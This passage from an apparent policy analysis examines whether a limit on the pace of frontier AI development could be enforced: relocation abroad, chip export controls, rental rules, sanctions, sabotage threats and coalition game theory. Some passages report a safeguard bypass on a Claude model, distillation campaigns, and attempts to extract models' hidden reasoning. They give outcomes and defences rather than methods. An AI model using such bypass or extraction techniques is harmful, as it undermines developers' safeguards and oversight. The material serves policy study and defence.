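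How much warning developers get also matters. One of the AI Futures Project's commenters estimates that a pacing law would take four to six years to become enforceable, including the time to pass the bill, create an agency and draft detailed rules. That would give developers plenty of time to finish a foreign site before the limit begins. Another commenter objected that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A law passed that quickly would give developers no time to build abroad first, but it would also leave officials little time to find gaps in it.

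A company could move development almost immediately if it already had a suitable site beyond the limit's reach, built for other reasons. The first stage of Stargate UAE, OpenAI's project with the Emirati company G42, is to provide 200 megawatts, close to what the Abilene site was running at the end of 2025. If OpenAI can use that capacity for research, it would not need to build a new site or find one to rent.

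### Who has moved so far

Chinese developers provide the clearest example of companies working around a rule on AI compute. From October 2023, American rules barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top chip importers, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules. The United States took three years to write a rule that plainly covered the practice, and the department now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited it.

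Developers also reacted before the new rule arrived. In early November 2026, when a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia made tighter controls more likely, Chinese companies contacted foreign data centres to reserve capacity, according to sources cited by Reuters in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times). A single contract can still be small by frontier standards. The British company Nscale will give Tencent access to 6,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). The Abilene site had about 100,000 chips of a slightly older type a year earlier.

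After Washington closed the rental route, some demand moved to chips the rule does not cover. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may now shift up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*. Those suppliers are struggling to meet demand, so a rule based on the origin of chips still has force, but it weakens as customers learn to do without the chips it covers.

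Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Within weeks, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology. Manus could move more easily than a company tied to huge data centres because it did not train frontier models, but the Chinese government still claimed the right to review its sale.

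American companies are expanding abroad too, though mainly in search of power, land and customers. The largest plans are in the Gulf. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the start of work on Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site within a planned five-gigawatt campus. According to Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), the UAE was expected to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year under the wider agreement. She regards flexible regulation, along with capital and energy, as part of such countries' appeal.

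Seventeen months later, the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. In October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that everything after the first gigawatt was still only planned. Iranian strikes had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and the country was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller, better-protected sites. Dispersing the campus makes it less useful as a refuge for frontier training, because large training runs work best when the chips are close together. The project also relies on American chips and partners, so Washington could still impose conditions on it.

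Opposition to data centres in the United States may send more of them abroad. After the midterm elections of November 2026, in which many winning candidates had promised to restrict construction, Alphabet announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia. Anthropic's filing for its share sale mentions foreign sites as a way to "reduce concentration risks". *Data center diaspora*, by Sunnucks, quotes the industry executive Arnold Platz, who calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus". Stanislav Kazanov of the technology consultancy Innowise expects companies to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power before they leave the country. He also thinks that training, the part a succession limit would restrict, is more likely to move abroad than the systems that answer American users.

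Phillips-Robins and colleagues say this choice among states is why American projects can move so fast. A limit that only one state adopted would therefore be much easier to avoid than a federal one, unless it applied to sales in that state.

Threats to leave are much more common than departures. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In October 2026 Donald Trump warned that data centres could move to China if the United States turned them away, according to IANS's *Trump* (2026). American developers would have trouble moving there because export controls keep the best American chips out of China.

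The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* reports that on 20 November Trump promised "a tremendous tax" on American firms with AI data centres abroad, but gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. Such a tax could make a long succession limit harder to escape, even though Trump proposed it to keep construction at home and opposes slowing AI.

### Do the laxest rules win?

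If developers can choose their regulator, governments may compete for them by loosening the rules. But the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that a large market can also spread strict rules abroad, because companies want to keep its customers and often find it cheaper to make one product than a separate version for each market.

AI companies have sometimes stayed in the European market but offered their products there late or only in part. Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones the following April. It blamed the delay on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave companies based in the EU no direct rights to use them, though Europeans could use products that others built with the models. Meta had complained the year before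 that European regulation was unpredictable.

In both cases the company stayed in Europe but did not give the rest of the world the European version. A succession limit that applied only to sales would encourage the same response. A developer could sell last year's model in the strict market and this year's everywhere else, so it would not need a single worldwide product. Bradford's argument works better for rules on how a company builds its models, because a company cannot easily train the same model both slowly and quickly.

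The United States has more power than Europe to export such a rule because it has most of the compute and, as Platz points out, the capital and the customers. Companies also do not always prefer the loosest rules. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) describes an Austrian effort to attract leading AI companies to the EU, where stable law might appeal to those unsettled by political interference in the United States. He doubts that legal stability can make up for the lack of American compute.

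Climate policy gives a rough measure of how much activity moves when rules differ. When a country cuts its carbon emissions, some polluting production may shift abroad, which economists call carbon leakage. Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of 25 modelling studies found that leakage cancelled an average of 14% of the domestic cut, or 6% with a charge on imports from countries with weaker rules. Studies of how firms behaved under the EU's carbon market have generally found less leakage.

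That 14% figure is a poor guide to AI. A developer can move more easily than a steelworks, because it can send its code to a foreign cluster in hours. It also has more reason to move, because a steelworks' owner can stay and pay a carbon price, while a developer under a succession limit cannot pay to go faster. Because only a few developers work at the frontier, a single departure also matters much more, especially if the danger depends on the most capable model anywhere, as Fudenberg and Koh assume.

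## Applying a limit to foreign developers

A government can pursue its own developers abroad because their owners, customers or staff usually remain within its reach. A developer that was foreign from the start may have none of these within reach. The US government cannot legally require DeepSeek to wait a year between models. It can only withhold things DeepSeek needs or penalize the company for releasing models too quickly.

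A government can pressure a foreign developer with either of two aims. It may want the developer to comply with the limit, so it tries to make keeping the limit more attractive than breaking it. Or it may want to slow the developer down whether or not it complies, by denying it chips or models to copy. A measure encourages compliance only if the developer can end it by complying. The American ban on selling China the best AI chips can slow a Chinese company down, but it does not encourage the company to adopt a succession limit, because adopting one would bring it no closer to getting the chips.

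| Instrument | Main aim | What it acts on | Time to take effect | Effect on a model used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Denial | New compute | Months | Slows the research behind it |
| Controls on chip-making machines | Denial | Future domestic chips | Years | Slows later research |
| Chip location checks | Denial | Smuggling | Months, on new chips | Indirect |
| Limits on rented compute | Denial | Data centres abroad | Weeks to months | Slows the research behind it |
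| Restricted access to models | Denial | Copying | Hours to days | Leaves less to copy |
| Conditions on market access | Compliance | Sales | Months to years | Little or none |
| Sanctions | Either | Suppliers and finance | Days to years | Raises its cost |
| Threats of sabotage | Compliance | Data centres | Uncertain | Could stop it |

None of these lets an outside government inspect a model that a foreign laboratory keeps in-house, or order the laboratory to stop using it.

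### Chips and the machines that make them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remain banned. Donald Trump made an exception for the older H200 chip in December 2025. Under rules from January 2026, the Commerce Department decides each application separately, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers buy for domestic use, Chinese buyers must follow screening procedures, and a third party must test the chips in the United States.

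Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that these shipments had stopped. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Washington and Beijing had both been obstacles to the sales. Beijing restricts H200 imports because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

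Export controls take time to work because the chips a developer already has keep running. Suppose a follower's compute normally doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and the follower suddenly gets no new chips. Under his square-root rule, its own research would run at 71% of the expected speed after six months and at half after a year. Real controls take even longer to work because Chinese suppliers and smugglers replace some of the missing chips.

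Some of the banned chips have apparently reached Chinese developers. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study of leading Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The study found numerical patterns in the models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips. The patterns do not show where the chips were, and a developer could have rented them in Malaysia, since American rules did not clearly forbid such rentals at the time.

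Controls on chip-making machines are meant to stop China from making its own replacements for the chips it cannot import. The United States tightened these controls in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024). It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and extended its controls to more products made outside the country.

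Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay that argues for tighter controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories cannot get the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, but they can still use older deep-ultraviolet machines. Anthropic wants to close gaps in the rules on selling and servicing these older machines. Such controls would do little for a one-year limit starting now, because they mainly affect chips that would be made years later.

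### Finding chips and policing rented compute

Smuggled chips are easier to detect if their location can be checked remotely. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes one method. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip moved from southern Malaysia to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Malaysia.

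In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips. A smuggler would not install it, so the law would have to require it or the chips would have to stop working without it. Even a compulsory check can only show that a chip has gone missing, and someone still has to recover it. The check also does not identify who is using a chip that has stayed where it should be.

The American rule on remote access is meant to address that last problem. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review calculates that the threshold equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 334 of the newer B200s, a tiny fraction of a frontier training cluster.

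Chip sellers do much of the enforcement. They must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including how it checks who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the government presumes the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

The rule applies whatever the customer does with the compute, so it covers research on models that nobody outside the company will ever use. In this respect it goes further than any rule on sales. But it has several gaps:

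- Chips inside the United States are not exports, so the rule does not by its terms stop a Chinese company from renting them there.
- A company could spread its work over many unlinked data centres. It would need about 18 of them to get 6,000 B200s, each with mostly other customers, because an older rule covers centres that mainly serve Chinese companies. That would be awkward for one large training run but less so for many small experiments.
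- A court might find that the Commerce Department lacks the authority. WilmerHale points out that the department had itself supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought the law had to change first.

The House of Representatives has passed such a bill, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The bill would settle the legal doubt if it became law.

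### Cutting off access to models

The United States can also stop foreigners from using American models, and it tried this in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. On 12 June Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

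The government acted after a partner found a way around Fable's safeguards that it said gave users the abilities of the more dangerous Mythos. Gold (2026) writes in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. In late June the department let approved organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

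The order took effect within hours, much faster than any control on hardware, but it was also blunt. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider checking their users' nationality, because otherwise they may have to shut everyone out. The order also bound an American company, not foreign developers. They lost 18 days in which they might have used or copied two models, but they could continue their own research and keep using everything they had already collected.

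A narrower measure is to keep foreign customers but stop them from distilling the models. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges with Claude to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax in February 2026, and 151 million to one by Alibaba in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that such distillation undermines export controls, and that people then mistake the resulting progress for evidence that the controls do not work.

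Courts offer limited help. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a trade-secret claim against distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current American law. A computer-fraud claim might do better if the copier used false identities or evaded access limits. Even if a claim succeeded, the judgment would be hard to enforce against a company whose assets are in China.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore rely mostly on technical defences. Both now hide the full reasoning that their models write before answering. They also use automated classifiers to flag attempts to extract this reasoning, and check any reasoning that customers send back to the model.

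According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims to have early evidence that these defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. OpenAI claims that red-teamers, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and their figures measure different things. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so its figure would overstate the reduction if distillers have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's figure depends on how skilled and persistent its testers were.

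Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. A grey market in China already resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of which also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Training on these reconstructions greatly improved other models.

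Coding may be the hardest area to protect. A coding model edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, so the customer sees each action even if the model's reasoning stays hidden. A rival can train on those actions and use tests to check which code works. Coding is also the skill that matters most to a succession limit, since AI research is mostly software work.

### How much time denial could gain

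Controls can reduce either the follower's own research or its diffusion from the leader, and Gan calculates how much each reduction lengthens the catch-up time T*. For small changes,

∂T* / ∂ln a = −lead

∂T* / ∂ln δ = −(T* − lead)

where a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A 1% cut in the follower's own research therefore adds 1% of the lead to the catch-up time. A 1% cut in diffusion adds 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead.

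With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion and the follower's own research are equal, and a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the lead is only four months and the catch-up time is still 12, the follower must be copying more, so a 10% cut in diffusion adds about 0.8 months and the same cut in its own research adds about 0.4. With an eight-month lead, the cut in diffusion adds about 0.4 months and the cut in research about 0.8. Chip controls therefore add more time when the follower relies mainly on its own research, while defences against copying add more when it relies mainly on the leader.

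Gan also uses his full model to test larger cuts. Each risk below is the chance of a catastrophe anywhere if the leader pauses, moves its research compute to safety work, and then resumes at full speed.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
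| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

Most of the benefit comes from the longer pause that the controls allow. A government that tightened them but still paused for only 12 months would reduce the risk by one to four percentage points. All these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes the takeoff. Gan does not estimate what the controls would cost or whether a government could implement them.

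Based on the IFP figures, Chinese companies would lose about 44% of their compute if Washington completely stopped both remote access and smuggling and they found no substitutes. Under the square-root rule, that would slow their own research by 25%, as in the table's third row, and lengthen the catch-up time by a month and a half. Ending only remote access would add about 0.9 months by Gan's simpler formula. Both estimates may be too low, because a developer also needs compute to train on what it copies, while diffusion in the model continues at the same rate when compute falls.

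Defences against distillation could gain more time if the companies' claims are correct. If distillation accounts for half of all diffusion, permanently blocking 90% of it would cut diffusion by 45% and add two to three months. But a developer that harvests 90% less data may lose less than 90% of what it would have learned, because it can pick the most useful examples. These defences also don't affect the other channels of diffusion.

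These measures could give a pause of about a year some margin for error, which may be valuable if the catch-up estimate is wrong by a few months, but no combination of them extends a one-year catch-up time to five years.

### Using markets and sanctions to demand compliance

Conditions on market access are better suited to winning compliance, because a developer can meet them and keep selling. The European Union has the most developed powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models against foreign as well as European providers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

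The Act does not limit how often a provider may replace its best model. The Commission can act if a provider breaks its duties or if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, but not solely because a provider replaces its models quickly. European lawmakers would have to add a succession limit before the Commission could enforce one.

Like other rules on sales, the Act does not apply to a model that a foreign laboratory keeps in-house, and it expressly excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. But if a developer plans to sell a model in Europe, the Commission counts the model's lifecycle from the start of the main training run, so some duties can apply before release. A Chinese laboratory that used a strong successor in-house and sold only weaker models in Europe would owe the Commission little information about the stronger one.

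The EU could in principle require foreign developers to follow a limit everywhere as a condition of selling anything in Europe. It would then have to check what they do in-house, and China might refuse to admit the inspectors. A developer with few European customers might leave the European market instead. If it had released its models with open weights, Europeans could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

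Market pressure can work, but slowly. In April 2024, Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. ByteDance did not give up majority control of it until January 2026. TikTok had a huge American audience to lose, whereas some Chinese AI developers earn most of their money at home.

Sanctions can serve either aim. The US Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with American technology without a licence. The US government added Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, in January 2025, yet in November 2026 the company's GLM 5.3 was still only months behind the American frontier. The listing may have slowed the company but did not stop it from competing. Huawei was listed in 2019. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, but two years later it released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip.

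Financial sanctions could go further by freezing a developer's foreign assets and cutting it off from payments in dollars, but they would probably not make it accept a limit. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, counts about a third of the cases it studied as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Slowing down a technology that Beijing considers vital to its security would be among the harder goals to achieve with sanctions.

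### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from a dangerous bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing a decisive advantage could disrupt the rival's project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physically attack its data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much to gain from racing ahead.

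Unlike the other instruments, MAIM could directly stop a model that a laboratory uses only in-house. A state would threaten it to secure compliance, and carrying out the threat would result in denial.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND dispute the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction deters an attack by threatening retaliation. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, and the victim may retaliate. In a crisis, each side could then have a reason to act before the other.

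A succession limit makes the threat even harder to use. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, but a laboratory that secretly trains a model beyond the limit may leave no visible sign. A state would have to risk war over intelligence that could be wrong, and a successful attack might only delay a project that kept copies of its models elsewhere. Rivals could also make the same threat against the United States, whose data centres would be the most obvious targets because it has most of the world's advanced AI clusters and the strongest models.

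### Buying time or winning consent

Denying technology to a rival may give a country that slows down alone more time, but it may also make the rival less willing to slow down too. Anthropic is more optimistic in *2028*. It thinks tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China have the best prospects while the lead is large. In a close race, companies on both sides would feel more pressure to skip safety work, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. A country with a comfortable lead can also wait while it negotiates.

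The opposing view is that China will not help to lock in its own disadvantage. If the United States denies China chips and then proposes that both countries stop, the agreement would keep China in second place, and Beijing would have reason to see the limit as another export control. Chinese officials already object to American rules that bind companies in other countries. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes a complaint about "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" from the foreign response to the November rule. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule.

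Gan's model of a joint pause partly supports both views. Controls that lengthen the follower's catch-up time give the leader longer to respond if the follower secretly breaks the agreement. But if the controls also raise the leader's expected share of control after a race from 50% to 55%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating. In his example, that change alone shortens the time both countries would keep a voluntary agreement from about 19 months to 11.

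Recent diplomacy gives each side some support. The new controls did not end the talks. Two days after the Commerce Department released the remote-access rule, Xi Jinping welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, and the two leaders agreed to draw up a plan for stable relations. However, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. A friendly summit also falls far short of an agreement to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

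The US government has also traded controls away. In 2025 it extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm in which they own at least a 50% stake. That November it suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year as part of trade negotiations with China (Hill, 2025, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule*). A control can therefore be useful in bargaining, but a government that trades it away loses the delay it provided. Rivals may also conclude that they can get controls lifted through trade concessions without slowing their AI development.

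Denying chips to China also makes verification harder. Under a common limit, each country would probably have to declare its chips. A Chinese developer with smuggled chips could not report them without exposing its suppliers to American enforcement. An amnesty for chips already in China would remove that problem, though it would reward the smuggling.

The United States could instead offer compute in return for compliance. The H200 licences already set conditions on volume and buyers, and Washington could add one on the pace of development. But once a chip has reached China, the United States cannot easily take it back if the buyer breaks its promise. Renting would be safer for Washington because an American data centre can cut off a customer within minutes. The November rule, as written, does not forbid such rentals. But Beijing may not want its developers to depend on compute that can be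 cut off so quickly, and it was already holding back H200s that Washington had agreed to sell.

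## Which developers and states must take part

Chip controls and similar measures can add months to a leader's head start. A limit meant to last longer needs the consent of other developers and states. Each extra party makes agreement harder, so negotiators would want the smallest coalition that is both effective and stable. A coalition is effective if no outsider can undo its joint limit while the limit lasts, and stable if no member gains by leaving. The smallest effective coalition may be too large to be stable.

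### Why the group that works may not hold together

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No court can compel a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in it. A treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

In a simplified version of Barrett's models, ten identical countries each decide whether to cut pollution. Each cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and benefits all ten countries by 1 each. If all ten cut, each gains 6.5. If only three cut, each of the three loses 0.5, so they would not cut. If four cut, each of the four gains 0.5, and none will leave because the other three would then stop too. But a fifth country already gets 4 from the others' cuts and would get only 1.5 if it joined them. The treaty therefore stops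 at four members and achieves 40% of the possible gain.

The payoffs from the earlier three-lab contract, based on Gan's model, lead to a similar result, though Gan does not use them this way. Two labs that keep the interval between frontier models while the third races get 134 each. If one of them left, the other would race too, since it would get 100 by racing and 94 by waiting alone. The lab that left would then also get 100, so neither leaves. The third lab gets 219 if it stays out and 206 if it joins, so it stays out. The two-lab coalition is stable but ineffective, because the third lab finishes its takeoff a year before the other two.

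The pair could threaten to go back to racing unless the third lab joined. Racing would leave the third lab with 100 points instead of 219, so it should give in if it believed the threat. But each lab in the pair would lose 34 points by carrying out the threat, so the third lab has little reason to believe it.

This result depends on Gan's assumption that each lab adds its own share of the danger. If only the most capable model matters, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, one racing lab cancels out the restraint of the other two. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett calls this a weakest-link problem and gives the example of smallpox, which could have returned from any country that failed to eliminate it. Two labs would gain nothing from an agreement that left out the third, so it would not last. An agreement among all three could last, because a lab that left would know that the others had no reason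 to continue. The effective coalition is then also the stable one, provided that every member fears the danger enough to prefer a joint limit to a race.

### A test for membership

Gan's constant-speed equation for a country's lead can also help determine who has to join. The test below is derived from that equation, but Gan does not report it.

Suppose the members of a coalition advance at a capped pace ν and start with a gap of G₀ over an outsider. As before, a is the speed of the outsider's own research and δ the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If a is no greater than ν, the outsider never draws level. If a is greater, it draws level after

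T = ln(1 + δG₀ / (a − ν)) / δ months.

The coalition must therefore bring in or hold back any outsider that could catch up before the limit ends. If the limit has no end date, this includes any outsider whose own research is faster than the capped pace, because it would eventually catch up. If the end date is firm, the coalition can ignore an outsider that is faster than the cap but needs longer than the limit to catch up. An outsider whose own research is slow could also catch up in time if its spies stole a model.

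Gan's square-root rule expresses the first condition in terms of compute. An outsider advances faster than a leader capped at half speed if it has more than a quarter of the research compute the leader would use at full speed. If the cap is a quarter of full speed, the threshold is a sixteenth. If the leader halts completely, any outsider that does its own research will eventually catch up.

### Who has the compute and who makes the chips

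American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of AI compute at around 11%, measured by power capacity. That measure probably overstates China's share, because less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, which counts GPU clusters by location, put the share at 15% in May 2025. Training is even more concentrated. A chart by Dror Poleg, updated in August 2026, attributes nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models to the United States and China.

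Chip production depends on a different set of states. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Probably only two or three plants support the process behind most of these chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that such plants need, and two or three companies, mainly South Korean, dominate high-bandwidth memory. Japan supplies other essential equipment. None of these states has a developer at the frontier, so a coalition would need them mainly to restrict others' access to chips.

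China is building its own AI chip supply chain. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.1 million high-end AI accelerators in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025 but only about 13% of the world market. But CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

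### One year or ten

The next table applies the membership test to five possible coalitions, using the leads and catch-up times given earlier. At half speed, developers would produce, for example, one new generation a year instead of two.

| Who keeps the limit | Nearest outsider | One-year halt | Ten-year halt | Ten years at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American lab | Another American lab, under two months behind | Fails within two months | Fails | Fails within four months |
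| All leading American labs | China, six or seven months behind | Borderline: China needs about 12 months | Fails | Holds while China has less than a quarter of the leader's compute |
| The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | China, with fewer chips | Holds by about six weeks | Fails, probably within two years | Holds for longer |
| The United States and China | Developers in third countries | Probably holds | Fails | Holds at first |
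| The United States, China and all third countries with large data centres | Small or secret projects | Holds | Holds only with limits on research | Holds only with limits on research |

One lab cannot keep an effective limit alone because its rivals have similar compute and hardly need to copy from it. A rule for all the leading American labs would remove that problem, but it would also have to cover newcomers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, others control much of the AI compute, so a company outside the rule might rent enough to take the lead. The government could prevent this by applying the rule to anyone who trains above a certain scale, or by making the five large compute owners check what their customers do.

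A one-year halt by the United States would leave no safety margin against China, but a year at half speed would leave a comfortable one. If China's own research runs at a quarter of full pace, as IFP's compute figures imply, then by the constant-speed formula a year at half speed would cut an American lead of 6.5 months in half.

Adding the chip-producing states helps less than their near-monopoly suggests. The six-week figure in the table is based on China losing all its rented and smuggled chips and finding no substitutes. Slowing China's own research to a fifth of its present speed would take much stricter controls, which under the square-root rule would have to remove 96% of its compute. Even then, China could copy what American developers had already done, and would catch up with a halted leader in about two years instead of one.

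Over ten years, even a half-speed cap might fail if China doesn't take part. *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will own 15% of the world's compute, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which leaves 69% for the United States. If both countries used the same share of their compute for research, China's research would run at about 47% of the full American pace, and a few more percentage points would take it past the cap.

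If the United States and China both take part, how long a halt stays effective depends on how quickly developers elsewhere could catch up. Scher and colleagues think the nearest third-country developer would probably take a couple of years. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, puts the institute's model only about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Bellamy has an interest in making the institute look good. But even if he is right, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have to get nine tenths of its progress from others to stay six months behind. By Gan's formula, it would need about 15 months to catch up after a halt, so a one-year halt by the two countries would still be effective.

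A ten-year halt would need nearly every country with substantial compute to take part, and would probably need limits on research as well as on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about two after ten years. The world's stock of AI compute has also grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If both trends continued, a country with a hundredth of the compute behind today's best models could match those models in about two years. A pact would slow both trends, since American and Chinese companies drive much of them, but it would have to slow them enormously to last a decade.

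### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their November 2025 draft of an agreement designed to last decades would impose a halt rather than a rate cap. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly below what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and research that brings superintelligence closer. Developers could keep running existing models.

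The draft starts with the United States and China because most frontier development takes place there and neither would accept a limit that left out the other. Scher and colleagues also expect that together the two could persuade or pressure nearly every other state to join. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That figure is the size of the American lead, and catching up would take longer, but either period would be far too short for what MIRI wants.

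The two countries would form the first Executive Council, which could admit others later. The council would decide by consensus, so each could block any change. Other members could recommend amendments but not vote on them. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, would not need to sign and could instead accept inspections under a separate arrangement. It already accepts inspections of its nuclear plants this way, without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

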